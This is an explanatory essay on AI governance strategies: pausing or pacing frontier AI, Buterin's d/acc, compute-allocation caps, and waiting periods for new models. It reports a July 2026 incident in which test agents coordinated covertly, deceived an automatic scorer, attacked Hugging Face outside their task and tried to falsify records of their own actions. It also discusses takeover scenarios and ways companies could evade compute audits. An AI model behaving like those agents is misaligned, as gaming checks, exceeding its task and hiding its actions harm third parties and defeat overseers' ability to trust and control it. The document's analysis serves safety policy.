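# Slowing frontier AI while building defensive and distributed alternatives

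## What it means to slow the frontier while building alternatives

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work that produces their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of that work. Some people who think it is moving too fast propose that companies and governments slow the development of the most capable systems. Meanwhile, other people, and often the same companies, would use the time to build protection against misuse and accidents, and to build AI that no single company or state controls.

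People who want to slow AI down mostly fear that it will become more capable faster than anyone can learn to understand or control it, while those who want to spread it widely mostly fear whoever ends up owning it. Many people hold both fears, and the strategy tries to address both. This is hard because a slowdown needs somebody with the power to enforce it, and whoever has that power could also end up controlling AI.

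### What goes into a frontier model

Developers build frontier models from computing power, data, algorithms and, increasingly, work done by earlier AI models. Slowing frontier development requires slowing at least one of these inputs.

Computing power, or compute, is the most physical of the four. Training takes large numbers of specialised chips, electricity to run them and fast links between them. *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's June 2026 account for Anthropic of how much of the company's research its Claude models now do, lists chip fabrication, grid expansion and the bandwidth between chips as things that might hold progress back even without any policy. A government can also deliberately limit compute by restricting chips or power, and a company can assign fewer chips to training.

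Data means text, code and images, plus the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Someone has to collect, license or build it, so a company can build less and a law can limit what the company may collect. But data is easy to copy, and a limit on new data doesn't affect data that already exists.

Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into capability. Nobody can take back a published idea, but Favaro and Clark point out that big ideas arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Each round uses compute, so a research compute cap (a limit on the computing power a company may spend on making models more capable) would also slow algorithmic progress.

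AI labour is the newest input to AI development, as models now write code, run experiments and read the results. A company can slow this input by not using a new model in its own research for a while, which is the idea behind a waiting period.

The four inputs do not have to slow together. If a rule stops large training runs while chips and research ideas keep accumulating, the unused stock, known as an overhang, may allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the rule ends.

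### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The earliest source of this strategy is a few paragraphs in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on threats to human survival. He argued that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanobots could end humanity. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others, and named this policy differential technological development. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long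 as possible.

Bostrom limited his pessimism about bans to technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. This matters for frontier AI, which currently needs a great many chips from very few factories. He also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up. He thought it could advise on policy and help build defences against nanotechnology, and that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. So a person who accepts differential development can still want AI sooner if they see it as a remedy rather than a hazard.

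### Pause, ban and pacing

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It has gathered 31,810 signatures. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The letter also called for research to turn towards making existing systems safer and more reliable, but it did not ask for a halt to AI development in general.

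That is a pause in the strict sense, a halt above some level of capability that lasts for a fixed time or until a condition is met, whereas a permanent ban has no planned end. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, also from the Future of Life Institute, is the best-known call for a prohibition and falls somewhere between the two. It calls for a halt to developing superintelligence until a broad consensus of scientists expects the work to be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The halt would be a long pause if that consensus formed in five years, but a permanent ban if it never formed. The statement doesn't specify how to measure either condition or who would decide whether it had been met. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the first 50,000 signers, and the total has since passed 134,000.

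Pacing is milder than either and means deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed without halting it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the term its fullest definition so far in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Training and technical progress would continue under his definition, but companies would take adequate time to align their models (make them reliably do what people intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

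A pause requires a limit that nobody may exceed and a rule for resuming development, while pacing requires an agreed speed of development and someone who can measure it from inside the companies.

Amodei also thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because nobody had a good plan for using the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause meant for alignment research. It applies less to the rest of the letter, whose signers also wanted time to set up regulators, auditing and liability rules, which did not require better models.

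### Defensive technology and distributed AI

The 2023 letter dealt with the speed of AI development. That November, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published *My techno-optimism* (2023), which focused on the direction of technological progress. He was responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that rejected nearly all restraint on technology. Buterin was uneasy about slowing anything. He pointed to a century of rising life expectancy and called the costs of even a decade of delay "incredibly high". But he argued that direction matters as well as magnitude, and that the pursuit of profit won't lead to the right direction on its own. He gave the example of the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He also thought AI deserved special care, as a new type of mind that might overtake its makers.

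Buterin called his programme d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The programme involves building things like air filtering against epidemics, faster vaccines, hardened operating systems and tools that help people recognise scams. Buterin argued that people who can protect themselves easily have less need of a strong authority to protect them, and his model was Switzerland, with its mountains and weak central government. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) read the essay as a synthesis of positions that people usually treat as opposed, including "slow down" and "go faster".

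A technology can be defensive or distributed without being both, though the two ideas are easy to confuse because the letter "d" is used for each, among other meanings. Defensive technology makes attacks harder or less harmful without giving attackers comparable help. In distributed AI, models, computing power and oversight are spread across many independent holders, so that none of them controls the whole.

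Anthropic's Project Glasswing is defensive and centralised. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the project's first weeks, so many that the hard part of cyber defence became patching them fast enough. Everyone who depends on that software benefits, but one company controls the model. That control is part of what makes the project defensive, because an attacker could use the same model to find the same vulnerabilities. Glasswing operates within what some call an adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available.

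Suppose somebody releases the weights of a model with the same skill, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Control of the model is then widely distributed, but the model is not defensive, because attackers get it on the same day as the people who write the patches. This worry divided the industry in the summer of 2026. Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic was absent from a letter supporting open models, and that Amodei cited the danger of cyberattacks and biological attacks but denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open models.

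Some technologies are both defensive and distributed, such as the open-source vaccines that Buterin wants people to be able to manufacture locally. Others fit neither description well. He admitted that pol.is, a tool that helps divided communities find points of agreement, is "democracy acceleration" and has little to do with defence.

Buterin was much less sure about superintelligence itself. He distrusted plans for one global body to build it, and so did respondents to his online polls. In all nine polls, a majority preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly with a ten-year head start, whoever the monopolist was. The polls were small, and people who answer a blockchain founder's polls are not a representative sample of the public. But Buterin also doubted that many competing AIs would stay in balance. Ethereum's developers had needed constant effort to bring one program's share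 of their network down from above 70% to under 45%, and a self-improving AI could pull ahead much faster. He asked in passing whether people might prefer a combination of both halves of the strategy, with a ban on extremely advanced AI research and a requirement that all permitted models be open source.

### What changed in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, calls to slow down came mostly from academics and outside critics. By the end of July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the people building the systems were coming to agree, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow down.

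One reason was AI's growing part in AI research. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Two experiments are more informative. In a recurring test, a model rewrites training code to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The other experiment tested ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one without losing the stronger one's ability. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the lost performance in a week, and a group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using roughly $18,000 of compute. Humans had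 chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Models were still weak at judging what to try next. Anthropic took moments where a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better step. A second model with access to the session's outcome rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If models come to do this part well too, they could build more capable successors, which would then do the same, a process called recursive self-improvement. In June Anthropic said this had not arrived and was not inevitable. By September Amodei wrote that it had started to happen across the industry and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

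Some outsiders saw the June account as marketing. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who complained of a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw no cause for concern in the evidence. Some skepticism is reasonable, because Anthropic is reporting on itself and has an interest in appearing far ahead. But even if readers discount the volume of code, the experiments are still evidence, since the same test gave a very different result a year later.

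The other reason was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI and described what happened in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them had tasks that a fault in the test made impossible, and they organised to deceive the automatic scorer. Some risked their own results by running experiments to gather information for the group. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets,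 apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, with some small successes.

The counts are approximate because the investigators never received some of the traffic and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. Even with considerable error in the counts, the finding that alarmed people still holds. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated against a target nobody had given them. Amodei concedes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. METR's evidence covers one week in July, so it cannot confirm or refute that forecast.

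On 28 July, days after news of the attack, employees of the leading companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces it in full, with 1,224 signers at the time. They write that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request is that Washington back work with other countries on the technology and institutions that pacing would need. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with quite different views of the danger could sign. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one count made that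 evening, signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI may well destroy civilisation, called the text decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft.

Amodei's September essay went further, since he wants the slowing to begin. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models (unlike those of 2023) are good subjects for study. He proposes three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

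1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access of the kind an employee has, so that they can check its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
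3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

By then OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after the incident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and Anthropic had halted some training, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace frontier development together. The Trump administration answered that America could not pause because China would not.

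These proposals address the first half of the strategy, slowing the frontier. The employees asked only for tools to slow down, and none of Amodei's three steps would distribute AI more widely. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", had combined both halves in a plan it published in July. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and forcing the companies to be more transparent, and to spread power among more companies and countries.

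## Whether to delay first, build first or do both at once

The AI Futures Project wants both to slow frontier AI and to build defensive and distributed alternatives, but even a government that agreed would have to decide where to start, because officials, engineers and political goodwill are limited. An engineer who spends the year checking a company's training runs can't also spend it securing hospital software. The right order depends mostly on how much faster defenders work when they have better AI.

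### The case for delaying first

Supporters of delay point out that new AI capabilities arrive within months, while defences that involve factories, laws or the habits of large organisations take years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He wrote that models that could barely program four years earlier were now doing most of the programming at the big AI companies.

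Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing only for himself, gives a starker version in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that making each new generation of AI safe takes time, and that developers who run short of time at some stage may build something that destroys humanity. Having AI do the safety research helps a lot, but the AI needs time too. Carlsmith says that people who admit such scenarios are realistic but still reject any serious slowdown are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those scenarios. This is a little unfair to opponents who expect a slowdown to fail or backfire, and he concedes in a note that scenarios where restraint makes things worse have to count too.

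A delay is also easier to undo than a release. A government can allow training to resume next year, but nobody can recall a model after the public has downloaded its weights. But ending a delay doesn't restore what people lost during it, so this argument supports a short delay better than a long one.

A slowdown helps only if people use the time it gives them. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause proposal by asking "what would you do with the extra time?", and the same question can be used to test any slowdown. He now answers that developers would study current models and the public would have more time to debate how society should use the technology.

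Other plans for using a delay need very different amounts of time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping the share of compute going to capabilities research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway recursive self-improvement) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would spend it setting up more durable limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would instead use a delay to make humans more intelligent, because they doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects the biological versions of that plan to take more than a decade, so a one-year delay would do almost nothing for it, though it would help Larsen and Dean's. A case for delay therefore needs both a use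 for the time and a delay long enough for that use.

### The case for building first

The simplest argument for building first is that the delay may never happen, and defences such as patched operating systems protect their users either way. The LessWrong user rahulxyz (2026) complains in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the companies endorsed pacing and then released several more models that seemed to beat their own previous records. The same companies' leaders signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and, by this account, did "approximately zero things" afterwards that resembled pacing. That goes too far, since OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some work after the July incident. Still, it would be rash to count on a delay that depends on the companies' continued goodwill.

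In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, separates the employees' letter's claim that automated AI research is dangerous from its claim that being able to slow it down is valuable. Someone can accept that automation is close and dangerous and still think that money and attention should go to defences, because slowing down postpones whatever good the next models would do.

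Delay can also come at the wrong time. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes, in its list of arguments against slowing, the idea that safety work probably goes better just before people build the risky AI, when they have something similar to study. If so, a year of delay would be worth more late than early, and people who use their political influence to get an early pause may not get another. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly argues that halting AI and then resuming later from a worse position looks like a "blunder". He is more sympathetic to pacing, which would let governments speed up when comfortable with security and resilience and slow down when progress threatened to overwhelm their institutions.

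Building first relies on defenders finishing, and they may not. Builders who have put off all work on slowing down will discover this when it's too late to start. An agreement between companies needs inspectors, definitions and legal permission, which nobody can improvise in an emergency. Carlsmith calls this work "building the brakes", and he thinks the case for having brakes is stronger than the case for pressing them now. Since brakes also have to be built, a sensible version of building first would include them.

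### The case for doing both at once

How people choose between these arguments depends a lot on how likely they think disaster is. In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%. The host, Rob Wiblin, said his own figure was similar and was almost the least convenient one to have. He thought people should go ahead at full speed for the benefits if the chance was one in a thousand, and should obviously change course if it was one in two. Between 1% and 10%, he found it unclear whether going slower was worth it, and Buterin said he felt the same pressure.

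Delaying AI and building defences at the same time can give people a plan that doesn't fail completely if they turn out to be wrong. If the delay collapses after six months, the defences built by then still work, and if the defences are late, the delay gives their builders more time. But each can only make up for the other's failure if they fail for different reasons. A government that turned against AI regulation might also cut its biosecurity budget, and then both the delay and the defensive work would fail.

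Carlsmith has the clearest account of how slowing fits with other safety work. He names three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it.

Risk evaluation, slowing down and safety progress are each much less useful without the others. Developers with no way to evaluate risk don't know when to slow down, and developers who slow down without making safety progress face the same danger when they start again. Carlsmith therefore prefers limits that apply again at every new level of capability to one long pause in which somebody solves the problem for good. These limits would work much like the policies in which AI companies promise to reach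 certain safety standards before going further. Someone has to be able to stop development ("red-lighting") and to approve the next step ("green-lighting"), and alignment research on real models has to continue in between. Researchers must therefore be allowed a good deal of computing power and fairly capable AI.

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by limiting compute, but he doubts that anyone could do it for decades, because research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than compute. If a delay will end whether or not people are ready, they need to do the safety work during it. He also disagrees with those who would drop technical work and campaign only for a ban, because he sees plausible futures, with and without a slowdown, in which technical work matters.

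Carlsmith's framework covers only part of the strategy. Secure hospital software could count as safety progress if it made the next model safer to build. But spreading AI among many owners isn't one of his three factors, and he discusses power mainly because he fears that an international system strong enough to restrain AI would concentrate control over it. A planner who follows him would therefore have good reasons to slow AI and build defences at the same time, but would need a separate argument for distribution.

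Venkatesh Rao's essay *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, published on his own site on 13 September 2026, supports pacing on accelerationist grounds. Its motto, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about moving carefully because fixing a mistake takes longer than avoiding it. For someone who wants a great deal of AI, the speed that matters is the average over many years, including any years lost to accidents and their political aftermath. Germany decided to close its nuclear plants after an accident in Japan, and a large AI disaster could set the AI industry back further than any pacing agreement would.

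This is a good argument as long as accidents are likely and pacing prevents them. If neither is true, an accelerationist gives up speed for nothing. But they may give up less speed than it seems. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, opponents of the employees' letter want AI to go fast, but the pace they have in mind is "not all that fast". That pace is very fast by historical standards, though slower than many of the signers expect. AI could therefore progress faster in one person's forecast with pacing than in another's without it.

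### Whether anyone can steer

All three approaches assume that people can influence what gets built and when. Buterin debated this with Guillaume Verdon in the a16z podcast episode *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), which also covered concentrated power and who gains when AI is open source and decentralised. Verdon runs Extropic and helped found effective accelerationism, a movement whose early manifestos describe technological growth as an unstoppable product of physics and market competition.

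Buterin explained his view to 80,000 Hours with a cartoon of a boy on a road with a bear behind him. In the accelerationist version, the only road leads to a bright castle, and the bear catches the boy if he dawdles. In the pessimist's version, the only road leads somewhere dark, and the good place is beside or behind him. Buterin's version keeps the bear but adds a fork, with the bright castle down one branch and a dark one down the other, so the boy has to both keep moving and choose a branch.

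Both sides can find some support in history. Carlsmith notes that governments already prohibit some research, such as work on chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks a government that seriously enforces such a law at home usually deters most people. He also notes that the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after joining a treaty banning such weapons, because nobody had an effective way to check. So a country can restrain its own researchers fairly well but has much less control over its rivals.

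Funding defensive technology is easier than prohibiting dangerous technology because it doesn't require rivals' consent. After Buterin's essay, for example, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First opened a programme for defensive companies, offering founders 12 weeks of living expenses in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. If Verdon's movement is right that nobody can hold technology back, delaying first will fail, but people can still choose which defences to fund.

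### How much defence depends on stronger AI

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable but still wanted to slow down during what he considers the most treacherous period. A small model shows how someone can hold both views.

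The numbers in this illustration are invented. Defenders need to finish 24 work-months, where one work-month is what they get done in a month at rate 1. With no delay, dangerous AI arrives in 12 months. Defenders use the best AI available to them, so they work at rate 1 for the first six months and then, with better models, at rate 2 for the next six. They finish 6 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 18 work-months, six too few.

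Suppose a policy postpones the danger by 12 months, to month 24. If the policy freezes AI, and defenders have only their original tools until the danger arrives, they finish 24 × 1 = 24 work-months, exactly enough. If it instead stretches the same progress over 24 months, defenders spend 12 months at each rate and finish 12 × 1 + 12 × 2 = 36 work-months.

Suppose instead that defence depends much more heavily on good AI, so that the rates are 0.2 and 3. With no delay, defenders finish 19.2 work-months. With the freeze, they have twice as long but finish only 4.8, a quarter as much. With stretched progress, they finish 38.4.

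This happens because the freeze adds slow months and removes fast ones. Stretching doubles both, so it gives twice the total of no delay, whatever the rates are. The freeze does worse than no delay whenever better AI would more than triple the defenders' speed.

But the result depends on how the freeze ends. The figure of 4.8 assumes that defenders never get a period with the better tools before the danger arrives. This could happen if developers used an overhang to jump straight to a dangerous model, or if a rival that had ignored the freeze built one first. If progress instead resumes at its old pace after 12 frozen months, defenders do get that period, and the freeze beats no delay at both pairs of rates. It does better still if it begins after the better tools arrive but before the dangerous model does.

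| What happens to AI progress | Danger arrives | Work done at rates 1 and 2 | Work done at rates 0.2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 12 | 18 | 19.2 |
| Frozen, with no better tools before the danger | Month 24 | 24 | 4.8 |
| Frozen for 12 months, then normal progress | Month 24 | 30 | 21.6 |
| Stretched evenly | Month 24 | 36 | 38.4 |
| Normal progress, then frozen for 12 months just before the danger | Month 24 | 42 | 55.2 |

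The late freeze puts the argument from AI Impacts into numbers, and it produces by far the largest gain. But it requires developers to stop just before models become dangerous, and nobody can see that point clearly, so it depends heavily on what Carlsmith calls risk evaluation. If developers stop a few months too late, they build the dangerous model without any delay. Stretching gives up some of the gain but doesn't require anyone to know exactly where the danger begins, which seems to me the best reason to prefer pacing to a pause.

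Real defences progress at very different rates. Finding software flaws now depends heavily on strong models, as Project Glasswing showed, but the people who install the patches work at much the same speed as before. Amodei's comparison of early alignment research to experiments on bacteria implies that the field was making almost no progress in 2023. If so, a freeze then would have achieved very little. Installing air filters or hiring inspectors hardly depends on the next model. Such work gains from any sort of delay, and there is no reason to wait to start it.

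The model leaves out attackers, who also use better AI. Stretching gives everyone the intermediate models for 12 months instead of six, and some people will use them to do harm. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise considerably as AI spreads the relevant skills, and that defences may not improve fast enough to offset this. He notes that this favours pausing earlier, if anyone is going to pause. Developers can reduce the problem by giving defenders a new model before everyone else, but only while they control who has it.

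The model also counts defences once defenders build them, but they protect no one until hospitals, utilities and governments install them. If those institutions adopt only half of what defenders produce, the 36 work-months from stretching shrink to 18, and the defenders fall short again despite the extra year. Better tools also do little to speed up some work, such as clinical trials, which have to wait for patients.

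### When the attacker is superintelligent

Defensive work might never be enough against a superintelligent system, though the discussion so far has assumed that some finite amount would be. Defenders prepare for attacks they can imagine, and a far more capable system could find one they can't. On this view, air filters and secure software are worth having against people who misuse weaker AI, but the only protection against a hostile superintelligence is not to build it. Anyone who believes this should put delay first and want it to last until alignment is solved, however long that takes.

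Supporters of d/acc can reply that defenders will have advanced AI as well, so unaided humans won't have to face a superintelligence. Whether this works depends on how far ahead the strongest system gets. Buterin described three possibilities in his 80,000 Hours interview. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a system that is 25% ahead today stays 25% ahead, and defenders can plan around it. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In the worst case, one developer makes a sudden discovery, uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else, and takes over everything. Buterin has also suggested that humans could keep up with AI by merging with it, though Wiblin suspected this was a vain hope.

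The reply is therefore fairly good if progress is gradual but poor if it comes in leaps. This gives supporters of d/acc a reason of their own to want pacing, which could keep leads small enough for defence to work. They also need the defenders' AI to keep acting in the defenders' interests. A defence made of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July would add to the danger.

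## Ways to slow frontier development and how much time each buys

Pacing can keep leads small only if someone can hold the leaders back, and there is little agreement on how to do that. Leicht argues that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack plans no one has proposed and supporters promise benefits that would never arrive. Existing plans restrict different things. Some limit research compute or the models researchers may use, some block models that nobody has shown to be safe, and others switch off the chips.

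*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides such plans into unconditional and conditional ones. An unconditional plan applies the same limit throughout, such as allowing at most 10% of compute for AI research. Under a conditional plan, companies slow down only if something happens, such as a bad risk assessment, so one company may have to slow down while its competitor carries on. Eli Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, whose model produced most of the estimates below. Where those estimates agree, it is partly because they share assumptions.

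Lifland also argues that almost every plan needs a reliable account of how companies use their chips, even if its rules don't mention compute. A company can get around nearly any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

### Capping the compute that goes into research

Larsen and Dean's compute cap relies on what they call verified compute allocation disclosures, which companies would produce in four steps:

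1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips in a database, with the hours it took, the type of chip and who started it. For a research job, the record includes the code and datasets, plus any agents or further jobs that it launched. For a job that runs a finished model, it includes which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results feed into training.
2. **Classification.** The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, because a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs made models more capable. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.
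3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. **Audit.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these reports somewhere that punishes false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks that California already requires and move to financial reports as soon as possible. Their example shows what a company might disclose before and after a slowdown:

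| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so the total for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This stops a company from relabelling capabilities research as safety work, but some useful alignment research would have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 20%.

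Larsen and Dean admit that the basic version isn't robust enough for a company with a strong reason to cheat. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are doing research on somebody else's computers and giving capabilities work a harmless label, either of which, they note, can happen without anyone lying. Executives might also lie, or staff might conspire without the executives knowing. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%, which would be a serious breach but still less than a third of the 66% in the example.

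*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposes minimum shares of compute in place of a cap, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. This avoids arguments about what counts as safety research, and auditors wouldn't need to judge anyone's intentions, because a company has little reason to do valuable capabilities research that its competitors can read. Raising the customer minimum to 100% would turn the rule into a pause that is easy to describe. The group thinks the US government could order such a pause with almost no preparation, but sees it as a stopgap.

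To see why a cap slows progress, it helps to have a rough formula for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software progress depends on researchers, human or AI, who think of ideas and write the code to test them, and on compute to run the tests. Suppose a company cuts its capabilities compute from 66% of its total to 15% and keeps the same labour. The compute term falls to (15/66)^0.45, or about 0.51, so software improves at about half its old speed. But AI researchers also run on chips covered by the cap, so their labour would fall too. If all labour fell in the same proportion as compute, progress would drop to 15/66 of its old speed, or about 23%. The real figure should be between 23%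 and 51%, because the human researchers would remain.

A cap on the share of compute used for research also gets weaker as total compute grows. In the AI Futures model, compute grows along a fixed path. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post that presents a variant of the model, puts the growth at about 180% a year. At that rate, a company that cut research from 66% to 15% of its compute would regain its original amount of research compute in about 17 months.

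These rough calculations make Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay to an intelligence explosion look reasonable. Research slows by half or more at first and then gradually recovers. Their estimate is for a 15% cap, so the 20% cap in their example would presumably give a shorter delay. A regulator who wanted a longer one would have to keep lowering the cap. Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any one detail of the proposal.

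The biggest uncertainty is how much compute matters compared with labour. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. When he counts that extra compute, AI's share falls below half, which he takes as an argument for restricting compute. If METR is closer to the truth, limiting which models researchers can use would be relatively more effective at slowing development.

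Of these instruments, a cap makes the most compute available to defenders. In the example, it moves 46 percentage points of compute out of capabilities work, 32 of them to customers. Hospitals and software companies could then run current models much more than they do now, but so could everyone else, including attackers. A cap by itself also doesn't make any customer spend the extra compute on defence. The August proposal is better in this respect because it reserves a share for safety research.

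In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. In his economic model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by at most about one more percentage point. This is a problem for supporters of caps, because nearly all the benefit comes without any slowdown. However, the regulator in Gan's model faces a deadline for every new capability, so the model excludes long delays by assumption. His result is a good argument for funding safety research even without a slowdown, but it doesn't show how much a delay of several years would help.

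### Making new models wait

A waiting period restricts AI labour by temporarily keeping a new model out of capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency lengthen it substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Amodei's reason for the short version is that it prevents the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each new model immediately starts work on the next. It also gives people some time to study a model before it contributes to its successor. In *Today's AI safety posts*, the blogger Reece (2026) thinks even 14 days would help stop a self-improvement loop from running out of control without review.

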